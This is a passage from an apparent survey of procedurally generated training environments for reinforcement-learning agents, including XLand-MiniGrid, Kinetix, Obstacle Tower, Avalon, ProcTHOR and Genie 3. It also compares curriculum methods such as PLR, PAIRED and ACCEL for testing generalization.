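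The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks, and both improved at a similar pace over repeated trials. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. They could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

AdA also did better on new tasks when trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million, especially when the network was large. The larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, while the smaller one combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. The number of different worlds and games probably matters more than the number of ways to combine them. The team made only one training run for each setting.

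*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) points out that DeepMind did not release XLand. Outsiders therefore could not rerun the experiments, try another algorithm on the same tasks, measure how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks, or confirm that the failed tasks were impossible. Other labs' scores would not be comparable either, because the normalization depends on DeepMind's own agents. Even with the code, few labs could have repeated the work, since a single AdA training run took five weeks.

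### Thousands of levels on one chip

Researchers traditionally ran the environment on a computer's main processor (CPU) and the neural network on a GPU, so observations and actions had to travel between the two at every step. Newer suites run both on the GPU. Many use JAX, a Python library that compiles calculations on arrays for GPUs and similar chips. For a grid game, this works roughly as follows:

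1. The program stores each level as arrays of fixed size, such as a 13×13 grid of tile numbers, the agent's position and the state of the random number generator.
2. The developer writes a function that takes one level and one action, and returns the updated level, the new observation and the reward.
3. The program stacks 8,192 levels, so the grids become one array of 8,192×13×13 numbers. JAX turns the function for one level into a function that advances all 8,192 together.
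4. The network processes all the observations in one pass and chooses 8,192 actions.
5. After repeating this for a set number of steps, PPO updates the network from the experience, which is already in the GPU's memory.

When an episode ends, the program replaces that level with a new one and the other levels carry on. Everything stays on the chip.

For *Kinetix* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues wrote a 2D physics engine in JAX, modelled on the older Box2D. The new engine was 4 times as fast as Box2D when run alone and 30 times as fast when used to train an agent. They attribute the larger speedup during training to keeping the whole training loop on the GPU.

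### What GPU simulation costs

Arrays can't grow while the program runs, so every level needs room for the largest case. If one task has 18 rules and another has two, both take up 18 slots. XLand-MiniGrid slows down with more rules, and larger grids can slow it considerably.

Branching also wastes computation, because the GPU applies the same instructions to every level. When the agent opens a door in one level and picks up a ball in another, the program usually computes both outcomes for both levels and discards the wrong ones. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the slowdown on large grids.

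Developers also have to rewrite the game to run on GPUs. XLand-MiniGrid was written from scratch, but its task generator was still too complicated to run efficiently in JAX, so it uses tasks generated in advance.

*PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) has all of these problems because it translates PuzzleScript, a language in which people have written thousands of tile-based puzzle games, into JAX. A PuzzleScript game is a list of rules, such as "a player who moves toward a crate pushes it". The rules run in order, and each repeats until it has no further effect, so a GPU can't run them all at once. On a machine with RTX 4090 GPUs, the JAX versions ran 2 to 16 times as fast as the originals. JAX was fastest for games with few rules. For games with many rules, C++ code on several CPU cores was competitive and didn't need JAX's long compilation.

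*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches high speeds without moving the game to the GPU. A language model writes each game in JavaScript, and many copies run on CPU cores inside the training program. The games draw each image directly into the memory that the trainer reads, which avoids slow copying. Truong and colleagues cloned all 16 Procgen games and eight Atari games this way.

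The training speeds in the table include the time to run and update the network. The figure for Craftax-MA, a version of Craftax for several agents, comes from *Multi-Agent Craftax*, where a run of 250 million steps with four agents took 57 minutes.

| Environment | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| XLand | 8 TPUv3s | 50,000 |
| Craftax-MA, four agents | 1 L40S GPU | 73,000 |
| XLand-MiniGrid | 1 A100 GPU | Nearly 1 million |
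| Procgen, original games | 4 H100 GPUs and 92 CPU cores | 372,000 |
| Procgen, PlayTrain clones | 4 H100 GPUs and 92 CPU cores | 838,000 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because the networks and observations differ in the others. A faster simulator doesn't help once the network is the slowest part. In their fastest setup, Truong and colleagues reached 1.07 million steps per second over all 24 games with the small Nature-CNN network, but 350,000 with the deeper IMPALA network.

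PlayTrain may matter more because it lets researchers change games easily. A single prompt can usually produce a version of *Breakout* with three balls, or of *Q\*bert* with a much larger map, which makes out-of-distribution tests much easier to build. The automatic checks confirm only that a game runs and gives the same result when the same actions are repeated, so a person still has to play it to see whether the rules are right. The clones also differ from the originals in some details, so scores on them cannot be compared with published Procgen scores.

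### XLand-MiniGrid's trees of rules

XLand-MiniGrid combines XLand's changing rules and goals with MiniGrid's simple tile world. Each task is a tree with the goal at the top. In one example, the goal is to put a red circle next to a green circle, but the level starts without a red circle. A rule turns a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are next to each other. The agent therefore has to bring the pyramid and square together, then carry the red circle to the green one.

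The generator starts from the goal and works backwards. It picks a rule that produces an object the goal needs, then perhaps another rule that produces an object the first rule needs, and so on. Only the objects at the bottom of this tree of rules are on the grid at the start, in random positions. The generator also adds misleading rules. In the example, putting the purple square next to a yellow circle makes the task unsolvable until the next trial. The agent sees neither the rules nor the goal, so it has to experiment and remember what happened.

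Nikulin and colleagues provide four sets of a million tasks each, called trivial, small, medium and high, as well as three-million-task versions of medium and high. In the trivial set, every object the goal requires is already on the grid. The hardest tasks have up to 18 rules.

Their baseline, RL² trained with PPO, keeps its memory from one trial to the next. They gave it 25 trials on each of 4,096 tasks. They recommend comparing agents by the 20th percentile because easy tasks dominate the average. The baseline was far from optimal, especially by that measure.

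They also trained it on the high set for a trillion steps, five times as many as DeepMind's final XLand agents were trained for, but it still performed well below optimal. With the default time limit, a trillion steps allow at least 2,000 attempts per task on average, so a lack of practice can't be the main problem. The network or the training method is a more likely cause. At XLand-MiniGrid's top training speed of nearly six million steps per second on several A100s, a trillion steps would take about two days. AdA needed over a week on 64 TPUs for 25 billion steps, so at that rate a trillion would have taken more than 40 weeks.

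Nikulin and colleagues removed some types of goal from training, then tested the agent on 4,096 tasks that combined those goals with familiar types of rule. A large gap between training and test performance remained on all the benchmarks, even the trivial one. Types of goal have no natural order, and Kirk and colleagues expect generalization to be hardest when a variable of this kind takes a new value.

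*XLand-100B* (2024) is a large dataset built on XLand-MiniGrid for in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network improves at a task by using its record of earlier attempts instead of changing its weights. Such methods need training on many different tasks to generalize, and the resources required had limited most earlier work to very simple or very small sets of tasks. The dataset lets researchers train a network without first collecting the experience themselves.

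### Kinetix: random machines and hand-made tests

Kinetix, which shares several developers with Craftax, generates two-dimensional physics problems. A level contains circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls all the motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. This goal covers tasks as different as walking, pinball and landing a spacecraft.

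The generator adds shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to an existing shape. It discards levels that get solved even if the agent does nothing, but it can't easily detect impossible ones. During training, a selection method therefore favors levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 5 billion steps on random levels and tested them on 74 hand-made ones. This is an out-of-distribution test because the random generator, although it could in principle produce any of the hand-made levels, would almost never produce one such as a working pinball table.

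The agents solved most of the small levels zero-shot and some of the medium ones. On the large levels they improved slowly and unevenly, perhaps partly because more of the random levels at that size are impossible. In a separate test, an agent had to steer various machines toward a target. It did very well with a car and a machine with thrusters, slightly worse with a snake, and less well with random three-part machines.

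The researchers then trained a general agent further on each of the large hand-made levels and compared it with new agents trained only on that level. The general agent did better overall, though it learned more slowly on one obstacle course. On a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed for a jump. A new agent never reached the goal in a billion steps. Without any practice on the level, the general agent reached it in about 5% of attempts, and a little further training made it reliable. Successes like this occurred on only 2 of the 74 levels.

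PuzzleJAX also uses levels made by people, but Earle and colleagues trained and tested each reinforcement learning agent on the same game's levels, so their results don't measure generalization. A simple search completely solved half the games in a small selection and generally did better than the learning agents. In one game, the agent earned reward for getting closer to a door and ended up stuck on the floor below it. Language models did poorly, but the tests did not include the newest ones.

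### What billions of steps reveal

A short training run can rank algorithms in the wrong order. *Multi-Agent Craftax* includes a cooperative version of Craftax with a miner, a forager and a warrior, who have to trade. MAPPO, a form of PPO that pools the agents' information during training, learned fastest at first but had the lowest return after a billion steps. The final returns were close, so this is weak evidence that MAPPO is worse, but a run of a few million steps would have made it look clearly better.

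Longer runs also show whether an agent is still improving or has reached a limit. Matthews and colleagues report that general skill in Kinetix emerged only after billions of steps, so a test after ten million would have missed it. In XLand-MiniGrid, training for a trillion steps showed that more experience would not be enough.

Billions of steps also let an agent encounter rare situations. Suppose a generator makes a new level for every episode, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and one level in a million contains a chasm. In 10 million steps, the agent plays 10,000 levels and has about a 1% chance of encountering a chasm. In 10 billion steps, it plays 10 million levels and encounters about ten. If the generator can't make chasms, the agent won't encounter any, no matter how long it trains.

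As in Crafter, levels never repeat, so the agent gains nothing by memorizing layouts and the generalization gap is close to zero. But a test on new seeds samples the same distribution again. A test of 1,000 levels will almost certainly contain no chasms, so an agent that always falls into chasms can still get a perfect score. PlayTrain's main experiments have this limitation because they train on a new seed every episode and test on eight held-out seeds of the same game.

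A wider test needs levels that the training generator never or almost never makes. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, ran such a test on AI agents that design machine-learning algorithms. They tuned the agents' instructions on different numbers of generated research tasks, then tested the instructions on areas of machine learning left out of the tuning. Instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better even in those areas.

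## Generating three-dimensional buildings and landscapes

Most of the generated games described so far are two-dimensional. An agent in Procgen's *Maze* sees every wall at once, and a red key in MiniGrid is always encoded by the same numbers. In a three-dimensional world, the agent sees through a camera at eye level or just behind its character. Walls and furniture hide whatever is behind them, a door looks different depending on the angle and lighting, and objects can fall or roll. A generator can therefore vary a level's appearance as well as its layout, and researchers can test generalization to each separately.

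Drawing these images and simulating the physics takes time. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), a climbing game from the game-engine company Unity, runs at about 100 steps per second on its lowest floor and 70 on floor 20. Procgen runs at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) generates furnished houses, and one copy of its simulator runs at 240 steps per second in small houses and 115 in large ones. Training the main ProcTHOR agent for 423 million steps took about five days on 12 GPUs, or roughly 1,000 steps per second. XLand-MiniGrid trains agents about a thousand times faster on a single GPU. Researchers usually have to train agents for fewer steps in three-dimensional environments, so a low score may partly reflect too little training.

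### How Obstacle Tower builds a floor

The agent climbs a tower against a timer, and the episode ends if it runs out of time or hits a pit or an enemy. Each floor has a starting room and an exit, often with puzzles, keys and locked doors in between. The generator builds a floor in four stages:

1. It draws a plan of what the agent must do, called a mission graph. The graph begins as two connected points, the start and the exit. Rewriting rules then insert others, such as a room with a key and a door that needs it. Each room has a number for how many locked doors the agent must open to reach it.
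2. A second set of rules turns the graph into a grid of connected rooms.
3. The generator fills each room from a template, a small grid of 3×3 to 5×5 characters. Some characters stand for a particular object, and others for a category from which the generator picks at random.
4. It chooses one of five visual themes (Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern or Future), which sets the textures and the shapes of objects. It also sets the direction, strength and color of the light.

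Higher floors use different sequences of rewriting rules, which produce more complex plans.

### Same tower, new towers, unseen theme

Juliani and colleagues propose three tests. In the easiest, the agent trains and plays on one fixed tower, as in Atari. In the second, it trains on 100 seeds and plays five new ones. The hardest also uses new seeds, but with a visual theme the agent has never seen. They trained agents on the Ancient and Moorish themes and held out Industrial for testing.

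The table shows the average number of floors completed. The agents trained for 20 million steps, with small extra rewards for keys, doors and puzzles. The human players were 15 Unity employees, whose training was their first five minutes of play.

| Test | Humans | PPO, one training tower | PPO, 100 training towers | Rainbow, one training tower | Rainbow, 100 training towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
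| Fixed tower | 15.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| New seeds | 15.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| New seeds, unseen theme | 9.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The Rainbow agent trained on one tower completed seven floors of that tower but only one floor of other towers. Locked doors first appear on floor 5, and Juliani and colleagues suspect that this agent got past them by memorizing the way to the key. The agents trained on 100 towers never got past the locked doors, perhaps because they had no memory of which doors they had already tried.

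The unseen theme matters most for the Rainbow agent trained on 100 towers. Its score falls from 4.8 floors on the training towers to 3.4 with new seeds, which alone would suggest some general skill, and to 0.8 when the theme is new as well. The theme changes only the tower's appearance, so the agent had apparently learned what doors and obstacles look like in two particular styles. Testing with new seeds alone could not have revealed this, because those towers all use the familiar styles.

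People also did worse with the unseen theme, by about 40%, compared with 76% for the agent. Weaker players probably don't explain the human drop, because players in both conditions averaged about 12 floors during the first five minutes. The Industrial theme may be harder to interpret visually. Training on only two themes also gave the agent little incentive to learn features that would work in a new style.

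### The public challenge

Unity then ran a six-month competition that drew nearly 3,000 submissions. Contestants had 100 towers for training, and Unity tested their agents on five others. The winner, Alex Nichol, averaged 19.4 floors, compared with a little over three for Unity's baseline. The next two entries averaged 16 and 13.2. Nichol first trained a network to recognize objects such as boxes and doors, then trained the agent to imitate human play, and then improved it with a version of PPO that kept the agent close to the imitated behavior. The second-place team trained its agent for 10 billion steps. The top six entries all used recordings of human play, according to *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020), which presents an agent trained without them.

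Unity describes the winning score as similar to that of experienced human players. The comparison is rough because the employees had played an early version with 25 floors, while the later version has 100. Songbin Choi, who came third and played a great deal while recording demonstrations, estimated human performance at around floor 30.

The competition left out the unseen theme because the baseline agents had done so badly on it. We therefore can't tell from the winning score whether Nichol's agent would recognize a door in a new style. An agent could get much better at new towers in familiar styles and still fail when the style changes.

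### Avalon: twenty tasks with one reward

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) is a survival game in which the agent crosses wild terrain to find food. It creates different tasks by changing only the landscape, while the physics, controls and reward stay the same. The reward is the change in the agent's energy, which rises when it eats and falls when a predator attacks or it drops too far. XLand generates a new goal for each game, whereas Avalon might create a climbing task by putting fruit on top of a cliff.

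Each of the 16 basic tasks has one item of food and at most one obstacle. The tasks include jumping, hunting, stacking boxes and opening doors. Four other tasks combine these skills. For example, the generator can surround the food with a cliff that the agent can climb at only one place, and the cliff with a chasm that the agent can jump at only one place.

The test set has 50 fixed worlds per task, or 1,000 in total. To set a human standard, 32 volunteers played these worlds in virtual reality for about 215 hours, after practicing on two worlds per task. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is the human average. The agents below trained only on the basic tasks, for 50 million steps, and never saw the same world twice.

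| Task | PPO | DreamerV2 | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat nearby food | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Climb | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Open a door | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Throw | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of 16 basic tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average of 4 combined tasks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Ten times as much training raised IMPALA's average score across all 20 tasks from 0.20 to only 0.23. These scores depended on a curriculum that started with easy worlds and raised the difficulty as the agent improved. Without this curriculum, IMPALA scored zero on nearly every task.

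Agents that trained on all 20 tasks did no better on the combined tasks than agents that had never trained on them. The combined tasks were evidently too hard for these agents even with practice, so the low scores are not clear evidence of a failure to generalize. Some skills did transfer between basic tasks. Agents could partly learn to climb, descend and avoid predators when they trained on many tasks, but not when they trained on one of these alone.

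Agents can also score well with unexpected methods that the score doesn't reveal. Some opened doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, instead of lifting it by hand.

Avalon has settings for the colors and sizes of objects, but the standard benchmark leaves most of them fixed and mainly varies the terrain. It therefore tests generalization to new landscapes and new combinations of skills much more than to new appearances. A researcher could vary the color and size settings to build a test like Obstacle Tower's unseen theme.

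### How ProcTHOR furnishes a house

ProcTHOR trains simulated household robots, which need rooms that make sense. If toilets could be anywhere, an agent would have no reason to look for the bathroom first. The generator combines random choices with many hand-written rules:

1. It picks one of 16 house descriptions, which list the rooms, their relative sizes and which should connect. A bedroom and its bathroom might form one group, and the kitchen and living room another.
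2. It draws a rectangle whose size depends on the number of rooms, then cuts up to ten pieces from the corners to make a less regular outline.
3. It divides the outline between the groups, then divides each group's area into rooms.
4. It adds doors. A kitchen and living room may share an open space, but a bathroom always gets a proper door.
5. It chooses lighting and materials, including 40 wall colors, 122 wall textures and 55 floor materials.
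6. It places furniture, usually in the largest free rectangle in a room. Each type of object has a rating from 0 to 3 for how likely it is in each type of room, and rules for whether it belongs in a corner, along a wall or in the middle. Some objects come in groups, such as a table with chairs.
7. It hangs windows, paintings and televisions, then puts small objects on tables and counters.

Finally, a program checks that the agent can reach at least five positions in every room without moving anything. If it can't, the generator makes another house from the same description. This keeps the mix of house types the same but makes cramped versions of each type rarer.

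Deitke and colleagues generated 10,000 training houses in an hour on a workstation with four GPUs. Professional artists spent about 320 hours on the ten houses of ArchitecTHOR, a separate set built only for testing.

### Testing in houses from other sources

In the main task, the agent gets the name of an object, such as a bed, and has to find one. It succeeds if it stops within a meter of the object with the object in view. Deitke and colleagues trained agents on 10 to 10,000 generated houses, stopping each time the agent succeeded in 80% of training episodes. They then tested the agents in four sets of homes from outside the generator:

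- AI2-iTHOR has single rooms made by artists.
- RoboTHOR has apartments built from wall panels.
- ArchitecTHOR has larger houses made by artists.
- HM3D has three-dimensional scans of real homes.

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, without any training in the test homes.

| Training houses | AI2-iTHOR | RoboTHOR | ArchitecTHOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
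| 100 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 53.0 | 33.1 | 17.2 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 64.9 | 44.5 | 27.0 | 9.7 |

All four agents had the same training success and differed only in their test results. Deitke and colleagues conclude that training on more houses improves performance. This is clearly true for the first two test sets, but on real homes the agent trained on 10,000 houses did no better than the one trained on 100.

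Every ProcTHOR house follows the same rules, and an agent can learn to rely on them. For example, large objects in corners always have their backs to a wall, and every house has a single floor. Habits based on these rules work in any new house from the generator but may fail in a real one, so testing on another thousand generated houses would not reveal the problem. Scenes made by other people follow different rules, or none, so a good score there is harder to explain by familiarity with the generator.

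The four sets are not equally independent of ProcTHOR, however. Most of ProcTHOR's furniture comes from the same library as AI2-iTHOR's, and its probabilities for small objects, such as how often a mug sits on a table, come from the AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR rooms. ArchitecTHOR uses the same simulator as ProcTHOR. The scanned homes share none of this, and scores were by far the lowest there.

Scanned homes might also be harder. The fully trained agent's results help to separate the two explanations. Deitke and colleagues trained this agent for longer than the agents above, with randomized materials, and then trained it further on each benchmark's own homes.

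| Benchmark | Earlier or rival system (%) | ProcTHOR, no further training (%) | ProcTHOR, further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR | 68.4 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| RoboTHOR | 47.0 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| ArchitecTHOR | 18.5 | 31.4 | – |
| HM3D | 54.0 | 9.0 | 53.0 |

The agent beat systems trained on AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR at those same benchmarks, even though it had never seen any of their rooms. On HM3D, further training on 80 scanned homes raised its success rate at finding objects from 9% to 53%, so much of its initial failure came from unfamiliarity with scanned homes.

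It is less clear how much the generated houses contributed to the 53%, because a rival entry scored 54% and Deitke and colleagues don't report a result for the same network trained only on scans. A version with a larger network, trained in larger houses, scored 54.4% and took noticeably more direct routes than its rivals.

The benefit also depends on the task. In a test of moving objects with a robot arm, the ProcTHOR agent succeeded 37.9% of the time without further training, compared with 29.2% for the earlier system. In a test of putting a room back in order, it scored 3.8%, compared with 7.1%.

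### Worlds made by learned models

Newer generators can produce a scene from a written request. Jestel and colleagues mention Arena 5.0, which uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, to turn text prompts into three-dimensional scenarios for robots that move among people. A model may produce a different scene each time it is given the same prompt. But if it outputs a file for an ordinary simulator, as ProcTHOR does, researchers can inspect the scene, save it and use it for every agent.

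Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, has no such file and instead generates each image from a text description, the earlier images and the user's actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). It produces 24 images per second, so one copy would take about 16 months to produce a billion. It keeps a world largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. Small errors accumulate, and agents can perform only a limited range of actions.

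Google DeepMind has tested its SIMA 2 agent in these worlds. The agent is a version of the Gemini language model fine-tuned largely on recordings of people playing in ten games and research environments. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes measured tests on two games that the agent had not trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game released in early access in 2024. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks, with 15 seeds for each. ASKA is probably the better test of unfamiliar worlds, because Gemini must have learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet.

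The SIMA team assessed the agent in Genie 3 worlds only qualitatively. These trials show that an agent trained mostly in video games can act in photorealistic scenes, but they don't provide a success rate to compare with another agent's. The agent also trained in Genie 3 worlds, with Gemini models setting tasks and judging the results. Because these worlds consist only of images, a person or another model has to judge whether the agent is within a meter of a bed, for example, which a conventional simulator can check directly. Mistaken judgments would distort the score.

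Controlled tests are difficult with Genie 3 for a similar reason. A researcher can request the same street in rain and in sunshine, or change the weather during play, but the rest of the street may not stay the same. In Obstacle Tower, by contrast, the researcher can change the theme while keeping the same seed.

Repeating a test exactly is also harder with a learned model than in Avalon, where the same seed and actions always give the same result. A fixed version of a learned model could in principle do this too if its developers also fixed its random choices, but two agents that act differently might still face different worlds. If one looks away from a doorway for two minutes, the doorway may have changed when it looks back, while an agent that kept watching would see the original. Developers also update their models. TechSpot reported in 2026 that Google had made Genie's worlds more consistent,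 which is useful for training but means that scores from the old and new versions come from different tests.

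## Choosing which generated levels to train on

A generator can produce far more levels than an agent has time to play, so researchers must choose which ones to train the agent on. The simplest approach is domain randomization, which samples levels at random throughout training. But an agent learns little from a maze it already solves every time, and nothing from one whose goal is walled off. Random levels may also lack structure, because blocks placed at random on a grid rarely form corridors.

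### Regret

Choosing the levels with the lowest returns doesn't solve the problem, because impossible levels have the lowest returns of all. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, propose choosing levels by regret, the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own return. Suppose reaching the goal of a maze earns 10 points:

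| Level | Best possible return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal beside the start | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal around a corner | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Goal at the end of a long maze | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent scores zero on the second and fourth levels, but only the fourth has regret, because a higher score is possible only on that level.

Dennis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use regret. They prove that a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds on every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that rewards for success and failure are clearly separated. However, training may never arrive at such a policy, and computing regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. The methods below therefore rely on estimates.

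### Prioritized level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a method (PLR) that repeats the levels from which the agent seems likely to learn most:

1. Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to use a new level or repeat an old one.
2. The agent plays the level and trains on the experience.
3. The program gives the level a score and stores it for future choices.

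PPO trains a network to predict future reward, and the original score is the average size of that network's prediction errors during an episode. These errors should be small on levels the agent always solves or always fails, and larger on levels it has only begun to solve.

The program ranks the stored levels by score and picks each with a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). With three levels and β = 1, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. The Procgen experiments used β = 0.1, which gives the top level a probability of over 99% until the ranking changes. Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so one in ten repeats favored levels that the agent had not played for a long time. PLR helped only when it combined the score rule with this second rule.

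With 200 easy training levels per Procgen game, PLR raised average test return by 28% over uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The 28% is an average of each game's ratio to the baseline, and it depends heavily on *BigFish*, where return rose from 3.7 to 10.9. Without *BigFish*, the average gain is about 17%. Combining PLR with a data-augmentation method raised the gain over all 16 games to 76%.

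In MiniGrid, PLR gradually moved to harder levels without difficulty labels. Researchers still build on it. For example, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses PLR's replay formula to choose stored levels.

### PAIRED: an adversary that builds levels

Dennis and colleagues' own method, PAIRED, trains three networks. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, the antagonist is a second agent, and the adversary builds levels for both:

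1. The adversary places the agent, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time.
2. Both agents play the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The protagonist trains to reduce this difference, while the adversary and antagonist train to increase it.

If the antagonist's best return is 8 and the protagonist averages 3, the estimated regret is 5. An impossible level gives both agents a return of zero, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. If faster solutions earn higher returns, the adversary does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. It therefore has to build harder levels as the protagonist improves.

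However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. In a car-racing test, the adversary built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist performed worse than an agent trained on random tracks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later brought PAIRED's results close to those of replay methods, partly by rewarding all three networks for less predictable choices.

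### Robust replay and ACCEL

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) combined the theory behind PAIRED with replay in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. In their method, robust PLR, the agent plays new random levels only to score them and trains only on replayed levels. They argue that training on random levels can pull the agent away from the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

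They also replaced the original score, which does not generally correspond to regret, with two new estimates of regret. Positive value loss counts only the errors where the outcome was better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the network's current prediction from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

Replay can only find levels that the random generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which also edits stored levels. In mazes, it starts with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, then has the agent play the edited level without training on it. It keeps the edited level only if estimated regret is high. Many small edits can turn an empty room into a complicated maze. The method works best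 when a small edit changes regret only slightly.

The methods need different access to the generator:

| Method | Source of levels | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| PLR and robust PLR | Random generation | Ability to reload a level from its seed |
| PAIRED | A trained adversary | Control over the level's parameters |
| ACCEL | Random generation and editing | Ability to change a stored level |

PLR therefore works with the original Procgen, while PAIRED and ACCEL need a generator that exposes its parameters.

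### Testing on levels that people designed

Researchers usually test these methods on mazes drawn by people. The training generator could produce most of these mazes, but it almost never would. The car-racing test uses copies of 20 Formula One tracks, which are too complex for the generator to produce.

The early papers reported large gains over domain randomization. In Dennis and colleagues' tests, PAIRED agents solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%, while agents trained on random levels never solved either. Robust PLR beat domain randomization on the mazes and the Formula One tracks. ACCEL solved 53% of generated mazes measuring 51×51 tiles, much larger than its training levels. PLR solved 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works in any maze without loops.

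### One billion steps of Craftax

Matthews and colleagues tried the replay and editing methods on Craftax, the survival game with nine floors. Each agent trained for a billion steps and then played 20 evaluation levels from the ordinary generator, with ten training runs per method. They tested three kinds of ACCEL edit on the surface world:

- The noise version alters the random numbers that shape the terrain.
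- The unrestricted version swaps any two tiles, at least one of them near the start.
- The restricted version allows only plausible swaps, such as stone for ore.

PLR did best. Random sampling, robust PLR and ACCEL with noise or restricted swaps were about equal, and ACCEL with unrestricted swaps did worst.

Matthews and colleagues suggest several reasons why random sampling did so well. Craftax's generator consistently makes good, solvable levels, so training on random ones does little harm. The test levels came from the same generator, and these methods generally show larger advantages on levels from elsewhere. Finally, they gave every method the same number of environment steps, but Robust PLR uses some of them only to score levels, so it made fewer updates to the network.

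### Do the estimates track regret?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a more basic problem with these estimates. They trained an agent with PLR to steer a simulated robot and tested it on 2,500 levels, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They compared the estimates with learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but also gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered.

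They suspect that the agent predicts its returns badly because it sees little of the level. Suppose a maze is worth 1 point and the agent always solves it, but predicts a return of only 0.6 because it can't see the goal. MaxMC subtracts the predicted return from the highest return so far, so the score is 0.4, although the true regret is 0. Now suppose the agent has never solved a second maze, which is solvable and also worth 1 point. Its highest return there is 0, so if the agent predicts 0.1, the score is −0.1, although the true regret is 1.

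They also checked which levels the methods had stored, averaging over the whole of training:

| Levels | Mean success rate (%) | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85 | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97 | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 69 | 0.01 |
| Random levels selected for learnability | 59 | 0.22 |

The agent could already solve most of the stored levels. Practice on them probably raised their success rates, but a good scoring method should then have lowered their scores so that other levels could replace them. The row for random levels shows that random sampling is wasteful. The average success rate was 69% but learnability was very low, so the agent must have solved nearly every level either almost always or almost never.

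The last row is Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability. It regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest learnability, an idea that Kinetix also uses. The method works only when each attempt ends in success or failure, and the extra testing is practical mainly in fast simulators.

Training on high-regret levels also worked when the researchers could compute regret itself. Picking the solvable levels with the highest failure rates performed as well as their method, but did poorly when impossible levels were allowed. The problem therefore seems to be the regret estimates, rather than the idea of training on high-regret levels.

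Rutherford and colleagues call hand-designed test levels arbitrary and propose testing each agent on the levels where it does worst. They sample 10,000 solvable levels, find each agent's worst ones, and run the agent on those again so that bad luck in the first round doesn't count against it. Most methods performed similarly on MiniGrid's hand-designed mazes, but Sampling for Learnability was significantly better on each agent's worst levels.

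### When random sampling wins

In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues score a level by how much a trial update on it changes the network's weights. They tested their method and four others on 12 mazes, with ten training runs each. The table shows success rates for random sampling and PLR.

| Maze | Random sampling | PLR |
|---|---|---|
| 16Rooms | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 16RoomsFD | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Labyrinth | 0.68 | 0.75 |
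| Maze | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

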